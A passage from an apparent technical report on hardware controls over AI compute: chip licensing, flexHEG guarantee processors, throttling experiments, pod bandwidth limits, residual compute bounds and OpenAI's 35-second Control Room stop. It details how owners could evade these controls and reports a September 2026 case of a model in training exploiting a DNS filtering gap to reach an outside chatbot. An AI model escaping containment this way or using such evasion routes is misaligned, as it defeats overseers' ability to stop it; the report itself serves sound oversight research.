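Adding blocks increases both the data each chip must send out and the number of signatures the authorizer must produce. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data per chip, which is roughly right for a thousand blocks, but 10,000 challenges of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes. A data center that lets nothing out through its data diodes would have to make an exception to use the scheme, and its operators would have to trust that the random-looking numbers did not encode stolen data. To renew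 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips twice a day, the authorizer would have to issue about 230,000 signatures per second, unless a later version let one signature cover many blocks.

Nobody has publicly shown a chip with even one of these blocks, and the design cannot be added to existing chips. It also remains unproved that the blocks would control every route through the chip. If they missed any, an owner could write programs that use only the unguarded routes. Petrie proposes auditing the layout and making sure that several blocks guard each route. Each block counts its own operations, which may be packets routed or additions performed, and Petrie gives no conversion from these into FLOP. This hardly matters for a plain off-switch, but a regulator who wanted to cap total computation would need to know the most FLOP that a chip could perform before enough of its blocks ran out.

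### A separate processor that checks rules

Petrie's two designs permit all computation or none. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would instead apply rules to what the chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) extends the security module that CNAS (2024) sketched. It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect the instructions and data going in and out and sign statements about them. It can also block the AI chip from operating if its owner or a group of governments has set it up to enforce a rule.

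How the chip is blocked depends on where the guarantee processor connects. In the design Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through a component that the guarantee processor controls. The guarantee processor halts the chip by making this component stop passing them on. The AI chip's own circuits don't need to be modified, and its maker doesn't have to reveal how they work, which should make the method easier to carry over from one chip model to another.

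The license requirement is one rule among others in this scheme. The guarantee processor would block the chip if too much time had passed since the last license, or if the license required a newer version of the rules than the one installed. An owner could not avoid a stricter rule by declining to install it, because the chip would stop when its license ran out. Petrie and colleagues give an update every three months as an example, and that interval could be changed.

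The most developed rule in the flexHEG papers is a cap on the total computation behind a model, which no meter on a single chip can enforce. Each interlock keeps a log that lists every chip that has contributed to the data it holds, along with that chip's FLOP count. Before one chip sends data to another, it sends its log. The receiving interlock adds entries for any chips missing from its own log and, where both logs list the same chip, keeps the higher count.

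The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A log for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that AI chips typically exchange, though it would add a lot to smaller messages. They suggest some chips could send summaries for a whole group.

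An owner might try to get around the cap by exporting a partly trained model and bringing it back in as if it were new data. One countermeasure is to admit large amounts of data only after an auditor has vouched for them. Another is to delay unexplained data. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten runs with nine delays between them, for a total delay of 27 months. Petrie and Aarne count ten delays, for a total of 30 months.

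The interlock still needs a way to measure how much its own chip has computed, which the method takes as given. Petrie and Aarne list performance counters, the chip's instructions and its power use as possible sources. They also propose that the developer declare each operation and that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results. That takes a fairly capable processor, because keeping up with just one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would require about 1/192 of the whole chip's computing power.

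Placing the interlock also involves a tradeoff between the computing power it needs and how fully it stops the chip. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighboring chips and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to 11 percent of the chip's own, against 3 percent for the traffic between neighbors and 0.5 percent for the network connection. They favor the network card, where encryption would take the least computing power and which outsiders could replace without the chipmaker's help. But a chip normally receives its instructions from the processor in its own server, and these need not pass through the network card. Blocking the card would cut the chip off from the rest of the cluster, but the chips inside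 one server might carry on, so this control is better at stopping large training runs than at halting individual chips.

According to Ansari, a single guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect physically than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who defeats that one processor defeats all of the protection. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much sending all of a chip's traffic through such a processor reduces performance. Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect that early versions may have to be less secure and use simpler rules.

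In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne estimated that a research program costing $10 million to $100 million could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing machines. Building the guarantee processor into the AI chips themselves would take longer, with 3.7 to 7.9 years between a chipmaker starting work and the new chips displacing the old ones in leading AI development. The one prototype they mention measures a chip's power use at high resolution from outside the chip. It could supply readings to a meter, but it does not control what the chip receives, as an interlock would.

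## How hardware can limit a chip's speed

A control can slow a chip by limiting its arithmetic or the data it receives. Either limit will slow a typical AI program, but only a limit on arithmetic caps every program the owner might run.

### Arithmetic and memory

Engineers describe a chip's speed with a rule called the roofline model:

speed (FLOP/s) ≤ the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

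Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can fetch from its main memory. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does on each byte it fetches. On Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with faster memory, programs that do fewer than about 206 operations per byte spend time waiting for memory, while the speed of the arithmetic units limits programs that do more, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026).

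While a language model answers a single question, the chip's speed can be limited by computation at one stage and by memory at another. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight (a learned number in the model) for many tokens each time it fetches it. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the weights again for every token. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes. If the chip is serving one user, it does one multiplication and one addition with each weight, or about one operation per byte. At that rate, an H200 runs at about 0.5 percent of its peak speed.

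Cutting the memory bandwidth to one-eighth would greatly slow this kind of decode, but the chip's peak speed would stay the same. The crossover on an H200 would move from 206 to about 1,650 operations per byte, and any program that does more operations per byte than that could still run at full speed.

Lowering the clock speed reduces the chip's peak speed. At 250 MHz instead of 2 GHz, an H100 cannot exceed 1.25×10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, whatever software it runs. Disabling seven-eighths of its cores, the units that do the calculations, would have the same effect. The control could also let the chip run at full speed for 10 milliseconds in every second and halt it for the rest. In the formula B + r·t, r would then be 1 percent of the peak, and B would be 10 milliseconds of work at full speed, or 10^13 FLOP.

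These methods have different effects on a model that is already running. In *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), decode took the same time at any clock speed above 400 MHz, in tests that went up to 1,400 MHz. Lowering the clock from 1,400 to 400 MHz would therefore cut peak FLOP/s by 71 percent without slowing decode. *GreenLLM* (2025) describes a similar leveling off. A cap of 1 percent of peak FLOP/s might not slow single-user decode on an H200, because it uses only 0.5 percent. Halting the chip 99 percent of the time would slow decode about a hundredfold, because the chip would fetch no data from memory during the halts.

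### The Princeton experiments

Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton University ran the most detailed tests of slowing a chip through its memory, described in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026). They looked for ways to slow an AI model that might be acting against its operators' wishes without shutting down everything else on the chip. They simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU, the generation before the H100, cycle by cycle. On it they ran matrix multiplications typical of prefill and decode in three openly available models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B.

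For each control, they reduced one resource in steps to one-eighth of its normal level, or raised one delay to eight times normal, and recorded how much performance fell. Performance here means one divided by running time, so an 80 percent cut makes a program take five times as long. They then designed circuits for the four controls they considered most promising:

- **Cache size.** The L2 cache is a store on the chip that all the cores share, and it is faster than main memory. It has 16 sections, called ways, and the control stops new data from entering some of them.
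- **Cache delay.** A buffer holds each request to the L2 cache for a set number of cycles.
- **Cache bandwidth.** A limiter lets the cache send at most one response in a set number of cycles.
- **Shared-memory access.** Each core has a small memory of its own, divided into 32 banks that it can normally use at the same time. The control makes the banks take turns, so that the core might reach only four at once.

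The circuits are small. By the study's formulas, the cache-size control needs 5,120 flip-flops (cells that store one bit each), the delay 10,680 and the bandwidth limiter 10,400. The shared-memory control needs only some extra logic and no flip-flops. At roughly 25 transistors per flip-flop, that comes to about 650,000 of the chip's roughly 54 billion transistors. All four designs adapt circuits that chipmakers already know how to build, which should make them easier to check.

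The controls also act quickly. Each changes level in a single cycle, and the program then settled at its new speed in about 5,000 cycles for shared-memory access, 5,000 to 7,000 for cache bandwidth and 80,000 for cache size. The cache-size control is slower because data already in the closed cache ways stays usable until other data replaces it. Ma and colleagues convert 80,000 cycles at 1,410 MHz into about 50 milliseconds, but it is actually 57 microseconds. An H100 at peak speed could do only about 6×10^10 FLOP in that time. Checking the signature on the order to slow down would probably take longer than the slowdown itself. The study gives no settling time for the cache delay, because the delay's effect on decode builds up at the end of the program.

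### The workload that slows least

The same eightfold cache delay cuts decode performance by 80 percent but prefill performance by only 3 percent, because prefill has much more arithmetic to do while it waits for data. A regulator could not rely on this control to cut a chip's speed by 80 percent, since an operator doing prefill would keep 97 percent of that speed. The slowdown a regulator can count on across all workloads is at most that of the workload the control affects least.

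The table applies this rule to all ten controls that Ma and colleagues tested, each at its deepest setting. The last column is the smaller of the two cuts.

| Control | Cut in prefill | Cut in decode | Smaller cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-memory clock | 60% | 68% | 60% |
| Clock of the on-chip network | 87% | 59% | 59% |
| Main-memory bandwidth | 34% | 51% | 34% |
| L2 cache clock | 70% | 30% | 30% |
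| Cache bandwidth (selected) | 66% | 19% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access (selected) | 63% | 17% | 17% |
| Main-memory delay | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| Cache size, by ways (selected) | 80% | 3% | 3% |
| Cache delay (selected) | 3% | 80% | 3% |
| Cache size, by sets | 71% | 1% | 1% |

None of the four selected controls guarantees a cut of even 20 percent on both programs, while slowing the main-memory clock guarantees 60 percent. The researchers passed over the clock controls because they slow too many kinds of program. That is sensible if the aim is to slow one suspicious model and spare the chip's other work, but a cap that has to hold whatever the operator does needs to slow everything.

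Even the 60 percent figure comes from only two programs. Under the roofline model, a program that fetches little from main memory could slow down much less. The study also tested six ordinary GPU programs, for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics, and the four selected controls generally slowed them far less than the language-model programs. Disabling cores slowed nearly all six. It was also the only control in the study that directly lowered the chip's peak computing speed, because the clock controls applied to the memory system and the on-chip network, not the cores.

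Combining controls could close some of the gaps. Together, the cuts to cache size and the cache delay should each reduce the speed of the program they affect most by about 80 percent, provided that neither offsets the other. But an operator could look for work between the two programs. When Ma and colleagues varied the number of tokens processed together from 128 to 4,096, the delay worked best on small batches and the other three selected controls worked best on large ones. Their effects crossed between 512 and 1,024 tokens. A batch of that size might avoid the full effect of both controls, and the study does not report how the combination performs there.

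It does report how pairs of controls interact on the original two programs. Most pairs overlap, because a program already held up by one shortage loses little more to a second. A few pairs reinforce each other. In prefill, a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well does extra damage. The study scores each pair with

score = log(P_ab × P_base / (P_a × P_b))

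where P_base is normal performance, P_a and P_b are performance under each control alone, and P_ab is performance under both. According to the text, a positive score means that the controls reinforce each other. The formula gives a negative score in that case, because P_ab is then unusually small. The text would be right if P stood for running time, so this is probably a slip in the definition.

### Rewritten software and training

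Ma and colleagues argue that better software could recover very little of the lost speed, because their test programs already divide up the work to suit the hardware and a scarce resource limits any program that depends on it. However, they did not test this by having anyone rewrite the programs for a slowed chip, and an operator could also make a program depend less on the scarce resource.

Larger batches are the simplest way to do this. An operator with many users could answer more of them at once, moving decode toward the batch sizes at which the cache delay has little effect. The limit would be the chip's memory, which has to hold the text of every conversation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions two other common ways of making inference more efficient. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits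 to 4 would cut weight traffic to a quarter, so an eightfold cut in memory bandwidth would have an effect closer to that of a twofold cut. Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. This also makes decode more like prefill.

The cache delay may also slow a model less in long conversations. Attention, the step in which a model refers back to earlier text, is much less sensitive to the delay than the rest of decode. It took up little of the running time in the Princeton simulations, but those covered at most 4,096 tokens of earlier text. The time for attention grows in proportion to the length of that text, so a model working through a long document would spend a larger share of its time on attention.

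None of these techniques would let a chip exceed a limit set by its clock speed or number of working cores, if that limit is calculated for the fastest number format the chip supports.

The study did not test training. Prefill is the closest comparison, because training also processes many tokens at once. Meta used sequences of 8,192 tokens for much of Llama 3.1 405B's training, twice the largest batch in the Princeton tests. Cache delay would therefore probably slow this kind of training only slightly, while a smaller cache might slow it considerably. But training also involves calculating how each weight should change, updating the weights and exchanging data with other chips, and nobody has published how these controls affect those steps. The effect on reinforcement learning is even harder to predict, because the model spends much of its time in decode, writing answers to learn from.

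### Limiting the links between chips

RAND's "Fixed Set" leaves each chip at full speed and limits how many can work together. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the maker assembles chips into a pod, where they can exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside. A pod of 128 H100s could perform at most 4×10^24 FLOP in a year, so it would need two and a half years at peak speed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

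Dividing chips into pods limits the size of a single training run but not the total amount of computation, because B + r·t stays the same for every chip. A data center with 100,000 H100s divided this way would still have a combined speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, and could use all of it to run copies of a finished model.

Today's clusters already have faster links within small groups of chips than between groups. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, notes that H100s come in groups of eight on one circuit board, while Nvidia's later GB200 system connects 72 chips in a rack. The slower links are still ample for training. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, an H100 can send 50 gigabytes per second to the wider network, so a pod of 128 could send out 6,400. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod of that size needed only 131 gigabytes per second to train Llama 3.1 405B.

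Their estimate shows why a much tighter limit on communication between pods might stop training but allow inference. In the usual training method, each pod trains on its own share of the data and, after every step, exchanges gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) with the other pods. For 405 billion weights at two bytes each, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds. A pod doing inference only has to exchange text, which takes 85 kilobytes per second at 40,000 tokens per second and 17 bits per token. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

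That gap has been shrinking. In a method called DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are combined, so the pods exchange data less often. Scher and Thiergart cite a test on a small model with 500 steps between exchanges, and another method that compresses gradients 117-fold. They judge that combining the two methods could plausibly reduce communication by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes per second. They therefore suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would make training take about a hundred times as long even with both methods.

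A further hundredfold saving would cancel the effect of the limit. The authority could not lower the limit much, because inference needs 85 of the 125 kilobytes, although compressing the text would leave some room. Work on such savings continues. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) no longer requires all the copies to match exactly after each exchange, and its models learn about as well as with ordinary DiLoCo. O'Gara and colleagues expect these advances to weaken limits on cluster size more than they weaken licensing, since a license applies to a chip regardless of its location or connections.

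The limit also needs exceptions. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 125 kilobytes per second would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing a fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. An operator could use those connections to combine copies of a model that the pods are training. At 6.2 seconds per step, the pods would run nearly 28,000 steps between exchanges, 56 times as many as in the small-model test, and it is unclear whether training would still work. The limit might also prevent a pod from producing images and video, which contain far more data than text.

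Another weakness, according to O'Gara and colleagues, is that chips in a pod can average their gradients before sending them out, so one compromised chip per pod might be enough to link the pods together. For 100,000 chips in pods of 128, that would be 782 chips, or less than 1 percent. If every chip had a license instead, an operator would have to defeat all 100,000 licenses to free the whole cluster. A fixed pod is also awkward to repair when a chip fails. As an alternative, they describe an adjustable cap, which gives each chip a cryptographic identity and lets an authority change how many other chips it may communicate with. Attackers could then try to forge an order that raises the cap.

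Some training may need little communication. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may come to use most of their training computation to generate text for models to learn from. The pods could do this as ordinary inference and send out only the text, while a smaller cluster updated the weights. The pods would occasionally need a new copy of the model, which they could load during the openings every 48 hours.

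## How much computing can continue after a license is withdrawn

A licensed chip runs at full speed until its license runs out, so if an authority stops issuing licenses to a fleet of chips, they will keep running until they use up the licenses they already have. The authority can calculate in advance the most computing the chips could do before they stop, and can lower that maximum by making each license permit less computing. However, smaller licenses also make the chips stop sooner when a new license accidentally fails to arrive.

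### The bound for a fleet

Residual compute is all the computation the chips can still do after something happens that should stop them. One example would be an evaluation showing that a model in training can design a dangerous virus.

After the event, the authority keeps issuing licenses until someone notices the problem, decides to act and shuts down the issuing system. If the last license goes out d seconds after the event, a chip with a peak speed of R operations per second can perform at most R·d operations before then, however many licenses it receives.

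Once the authority stops issuing licenses for a chip, the chip can use only those already issued. In the worst case, it has just loaded a license worth A operations and its owner has saved k more for it, so it can still perform (1 + k)·A operations. The k saved licenses include the last one issued if the chip has not yet loaded it.

A chip whose license has run out may not stop completely. Under RAND's scheme it would slow to 1 percent of its peak speed, and Petrie and colleagues consider always allowing "some basic set of safe actions". The bound has to assume that the owner uses this remaining rate, r0, for covered work, which adds at most r0·t of computation over t seconds.

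Adding these amounts and multiplying by the number of intact covered chips, N, gives

residual compute ≤ N × [R·d + (1 + k)·A + r0·t]

The authority must also add R·t for every bypassed or uncovered chip, because only its own speed limits such a chip. The formula slightly overestimates the limit. For example, it counts the leftover rate even while a chip still has a license. Over a short period, its result can also exceed N·R·t, in which case the true limit is N·R·t.

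The delay and the licenses add a fixed amount of computing, while the leftover rate and the uncontrolled chips add more the longer the halt lasts. At a leftover rate of 1 percent, 100,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days. About 130 H100s with no working control reach it in 90 days. Even with very small licenses, the authority can keep the total below 10^24 FLOP for three months only if the leftover rate is close to zero and nearly every chip has a working control.

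Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 runs its matrix units at about 1.83 GHz and performs up to 5.4×10^5 16-bit operations per cycle, so the license lasts 6.3 days and allows up to 5.4×10^20 FLOP. If 100,000 H100s have each just loaded one of these licenses, have no others saved, and halt completely when it runs out, they can still perform up to 5.4×10^25 FLOP. This is more than five times the EU's threshold and about two and a half times the estimated training computation of GPT-4. Issuing the last license an hour later would add 3.6×10^23 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the total.

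Normally, the chips would be at different points in their licenses, with about half a license left on average. But an operator who expected the withdrawal could restart every chip beforehand. In Petrie's design, a chip that restarts discards the rest of its license and loads the next one, so the whole fleet would then have full licenses.

### Idle time

A meter that counts operations limits how much work a chip does, but not when. The owner could leave the chip idle for two years and then use the whole allowance in a week, so the authority could never name a date after which the chips would do no more licensed work. Waiting would also let the owner achieve more with the same allowance. If software efficiency triples each year, 5.4×10^25 FLOP held back for three years will achieve as much as about 1.5×10^27 FLOP would today.

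Petrie's firmware design makes it harder to save a license for later use. A chip uses up its license while it sits idle with its clock running, and loses the license if it is unplugged. To keep a loaded license, an owner would have to stop the metered clock while leaving the power on. Whether this is possible depends on which of the chip's clocks the meter follows, which Petrie does not specify.

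Forfeiture also lets an authority with access to the building quickly cancel every loaded license by briefly cutting the power. This does not affect licenses that the owner has saved as files, so the (1 + k) in the formula becomes k.

But forfeiture also gives honest operators a reason to want a larger k. Large clusters break down every few hours, and a chip that loses its license at each restart needs a spare. Petrie suggests storing several licenses on the chip's machine to avoid interrupting work. With the sample license, one spare per chip raises the residual compute of 100,000 H100s by another 5.4×10^25 FLOP. A meter that kept its count through a power cut would make most of the spares unnecessary, but the allowance would also survive unplugging, storage and shipping, so a stolen chip would arrive ready to use.

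### Saved licenses

The sample license has no expiry date, so an owner could store a chip for six months, keep collecting licenses for it, and end up with about 29 unused ones. For 100,000 H100s, those licenses would allow 1.6×10^27 FLOP, enough to run the chips at full speed for six months after the authority stops issuing licenses.

Petrie's remedy is proof of use. Before issuing another license, the authority could require a signed statement from the chip that it has used the earlier ones. The chip records a license as used when it loads it, before doing any of the licensed work. If the authority accepts that record, the chip can have a full meter and another license waiting, so k is 1. The authority could instead require an empty meter, which reduces k to 0 but forces the chip to stop until the next license arrives.

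The authority could also choose a point in between, such as issuing the next license when a tenth of the current one remains. A chip would then never have more than 1.1 licenses' worth of work, so k would be 0.1. The new license would have to arrive within a tenth of the old one's running time, which is 15 hours for Petrie's sample license and about 17 minutes for a license that lasts under three hours.

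*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement. Chips would periodically send inspectors certificates of the work they had done, and would lose some functions if no confirmation came back within the expected time, so an owner who stopped reporting would lose full use of the chips. Inspectors could also compare the certificates to detect missing ones. If they know how many chips there are, and the owner says the chips ran almost continuously, only a complete set of certificates will account for the time.

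All of this assumes that the owner cannot copy the key the chip uses to sign its statements. An owner who had the key could sign a false proof of use and keep the license.

In Petrie's later design, with thousands of security blocks on each chip, a license answers a random challenge that a block has just generated, so an owner cannot collect licenses for future challenges. But an owner could still stockpile permission, because each block adds every valid license to its allowance, whether or not the allowance has run down. The owner could request a license, load it, and immediately request another, until the blocks had months of permission in their counters. To prevent this, the design needs either a maximum for the counter or a limit on how often the authorizer signs licenses. If the maximum were one license and each block had one open challenge at a time, the owner could have at most two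 licenses' worth of work per chip, one in the counter and one signed but not yet loaded. Cutting the power would cancel both, because the counter would restart at zero and the block would generate a new challenge.

The firmware design has no way to cancel saved licenses against the owner's will, but a willing owner could give them up. The chip accepts only licenses with a higher serial number than any it has used before, so the authority could issue one with a very high serial number and a tiny allowance. Once the chip had loaded that license, it would reject all the older ones, and it could sign a statement proving that the license had been loaded. Two governments that had agreed to a halt could use this method to show each other that they had no usable licenses saved.

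### Expiry dates and trusted clocks

Scher and Thiergart suggest writing an expiry date into the license, so that permission runs out even if the chip sits idle. If every license expires T seconds after the authority issues it, the last licensed operation comes no later than d + T after the event, and the licensed part of the fleet's residual compute is at most N·R·(d + T). Saved licenses don't raise this limit, because they expire too.

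This works only if the authority does not issue licenses far in advance. If a courier brought a drive with twelve licenses, each valid for a different month of the coming year, the chips could run for a year after the authority withdrew permission. T therefore has to extend to the latest expiry date on any license the authority has issued. A license that allows "30 days from activation" has the same weakness, since its owner can wait to activate it.

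A license can also limit both time and work. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the people affected by an AI agent help decide how much computing it gets. Each license names a model, a budget, and a start and end date, and the device halts when either the budget or the time runs out. The most a chip can do after the last license is issued is the smaller of (1 + k)·A and R·T. The end date also prevents the owner from saving unused budget for later.

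A chip can enforce an end date only if it keeps track of the date accurately, and its owner could interfere with its clock in several ways. Slowing the clock by 10 percent makes a license last 11 percent longer, which an authority could allow for. A clock that stops when the chip loses power is a bigger problem, because the chip could spend a year in a warehouse and start up with its license still valid. The license would then limit the chip's running time but not the date of its last operation. A clock that resets to a fixed date at every start is the worst case, because the owner could use one license forever by restarting the chip just before each expiry.

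O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could delete its licensing keys if its sensors detected interference with the clock. To keep the clock running, they propose two layers of batteries. Large batteries outside the protected enclosure would supply most of the power. If someone removed them, small ones inside would take over and trigger a defensive response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance. A capacitor could trigger the same response if the batteries drained faster than expected. Manufacturers might have to keep chips powered during shipment. O'Gara and colleagues present these ideas as subjects for research. The clock would have to work for years inside a hot machine whose owner has the most to gain from breaking it.

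A chip without a battery could instead get the date whenever it starts. In the version of Petrie's firmware design that requests a license at each start, the regulator's signed reply could include the date. The chip would have to reject slow replies, because an owner could otherwise hold one back for a month and set the chip's clock a month behind. Between restarts, the chip could keep time by counting its own clock cycles. Slowing that clock would postpone the license's expiry, but it would also slow the chip's arithmetic by the same proportion, so the chip would do no extra computation before the license expired. However, a power cut during a network failure would stop chips even if their licenses had days left.

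### Where the delay comes from

The time between the event and the last licensed operation has five parts. The table gives an example of each, with the most computing that 100,000 H100s could do in that time.

| Step | Example | Computation meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 30 minutes | 1.8×10^23 FLOP |
| Deciding to stop | 30 minutes | 1.8×10^23 FLOP |
| Ending the issue of licenses | 10 minutes | 6×10^22 FLOP |
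| Remaining validity | 6.3 days | 5.4×10^25 FLOP |
| Reaction on the chip | 1 second | 10^20 FLOP |

The time d covers detection, decision and the end of issuance. The detection and decision times are OpenAI's internal targets, the validity period comes from Petrie's sample license, and the other two values are illustrative.

Detection is the step whose duration is hardest to bound. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring software inspects every token a model produces and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, using about 20 percent extra computation. The 30-minute target starts when the software raises a concern. If the software misses the problem, the delay could be weeks. An authority can therefore promise a maximum delay counted from its own order, but it can promise one counted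 from the event itself only if it can show that detection always happens within a known time.

The default matters more than how quickly people decide. If licenses renew automatically until someone objects, computing continues while people decide whether to object. OpenAI's rule reverses this default by requiring staff to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem in time. A licensing authority could do the same by suspending renewals as soon as an alarm came in and resuming them once someone had explained it, but more false alarms would then interrupt legitimate work. Chandra and colleagues prefer a pause with review and due process to an instant kill switch, partly because people could manipulate the switch. They also rule out using their scheme for catastrophic or irreversible harm, where a long review would be most dangerous.

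When issuance ends depends on how the authority distributes its licenses. Petrie suggests that chipmakers could distribute them from their existing servers. The authority no longer controls a license that it has signed and placed on such a server if the owner can download it. The delay therefore lasts until every server, including any backups, has stopped handing out licenses.

The chip's own delay in responding adds almost no computing. Chandra and colleagues separate a slow loop, in which people decide on the next license, from a fast loop on the chip, which compares use with the budget and never needs a network connection. If the chip makes this comparison once a second, it exceeds the budget by about one part in 500,000 of the computing that the sample licenses allow.

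### OpenAI's 35-second stop

OpenAI's Control Room shows how briefly a license can remain valid after withdrawal if the chips are constantly connected to the authority. OpenAI announced the system on November 9, 2026, and includes it among the safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Every research job that uses a model's output has an identity number. When a job requests output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model on the GPUs) checks the number with a central service and rejects the request if the service has marked the job as stopped.

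The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's definition of the 35 seconds, which run from when Control Room receives an instruction to the moment "when further progress is no longer possible". The lag exists because the engines briefly store recent approvals to reduce the number of checks. Each stored approval works like a license valid for at most 35 seconds. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform 3.5×10^21 FLOP, about 15,000 times less than with Petrie's sample license. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the lag to zero.

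Such a short validity period leaves almost no protection against failures. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room denies all requests if the central service becomes unavailable. OpenAI can accept this because it owns the chips, the network and the service, and its own engineers can repair whichever fails. An authority that licensed other companies' chips in many countries would find this much harder to accept.

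Control Room also cannot replace a license in the chip, because it does not restrain the chip's owner. OpenAI designed it against misbehaving models and faulty research code, and an operator could evade it by installing an inference engine that skips the check. Its scope is also narrower. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the process behind a stopped job may keep running, although it can get no more output from a model. The GPUs stay on and can work for other jobs. The 35-second maximum is OpenAI's own figure for its own software, and the company has published no independent test of the system and no figures on how often it has used it.

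An incident two months earlier shows that those seconds may be only a small part of the delay. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone did so by hand about two and a half hours later. In the roughly two and three-quarter hours this took, 100,000 H100s could have performed about 10^24 FLOP. Control Room could have made up for the failed automatic stop, but staff would still have had to decide whether to stop the run.

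### How short the licenses would have to be

An authority that starts with a limit on residual compute can rearrange the bound to find the largest license it can issue. If C is the limit for the whole fleet, then

A ≤ (C/N − R·d − r0·t) / (1 + k)

If the limit is 10^24 FLOP for 100,000 H100s, a tenth of the EU's threshold, each chip may perform 10^19 FLOP after its license is withdrawn. An H100 running at full speed does this in 10,000 seconds, so a license can last at most 2 hours and 47 minutes, assuming no delay, no saved licenses and a complete halt. A license of that length would allow 1.9×10^13 clock cycles, about 1/54 as many as in Petrie's sample. If the limit also covers 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, the license has to be half as long. More realistic assumptions shorten it further.

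| Delay before the last license | Saved licenses | Longest license, 16-bit | Longest license, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 h 47 min | 1 h 23 min |
| 1 hour | 0 | 1 h 47 min | 23 min |
| 1 hour | 1 | 53 min | 12 min |

A delay as long as the one in OpenAI's September incident would use up the 16-bit limit before the last license was issued, so even a one-second license would be too long. Shorter licenses are worth having only if detection and decision are also fast. Reducing the delay also helps little when licenses are long. With six-day licenses, cutting it from an hour to 35 seconds would reduce the total by less than 1 percent.

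The maximum license length also depends on the size of the fleet. For a million H100s and the same limit, a license could last no more than 17 minutes, even with no delay. Newer and faster chips would shorten that maximum further, so if an authority kept its licenses at the same length while the industry grew, the amount of computing that could continue after a withdrawal would keep rising.

Running a chip continuously for five years would take nearly 16,000 licenses of 2 hours and 47 minutes each, which would be easy to issue in some designs and impossible in others. A firmware scheme that permanently uses up one spare eFuse per license would run out after perhaps a hundred licenses. One variant of Petrie's security block counts licenses to avoid relying on random numbers. In that variant, 2,000 one-time memory bits are enough for daily licenses over five years, but the shorter licenses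 would need about eight times as many. Challenges based on random numbers avoid this memory limit. The authority would have to sign ten licenses per second for 100,000 chips, or 100,000 per second if each chip had 10,000 blocks that needed separate signatures. O'Gara and colleagues list how much work each license should allow as an open research question.

### License length against outages

Licenses this short conflict with Petrie's recommendation that licenses stay valid for days to protect against network failures. In three days, 100,000 H100s can perform 2.6×10^25 FLOP, 26 times the limit in the example. Petrie offers "days" only as an illustration and gives no data on how long real outages last, but the conflict does not depend on the exact figure. A chip cannot tell whether the authority has lost its connection or decided to stop issuing licenses, so any computing it can do during an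 outage is also possible after a deliberate stop.

If every chip must be able to run at full speed through an outage of a given length, the fleet must always have enough licensed computing in reserve to cover it, and no license design can prevent that reserve from being used after a license is withdrawn. If 100,000 H100s are limited to 10^24 FLOP after withdrawal, they cannot run at full speed through an outage longer than 2 hours and 47 minutes. Dividing the permission into smaller licenses makes no difference if they arrive together. If a courier brings a week's supply on a drive once a week, the chips can do a week's work whether the drive holds one large license or about 60 small ones.

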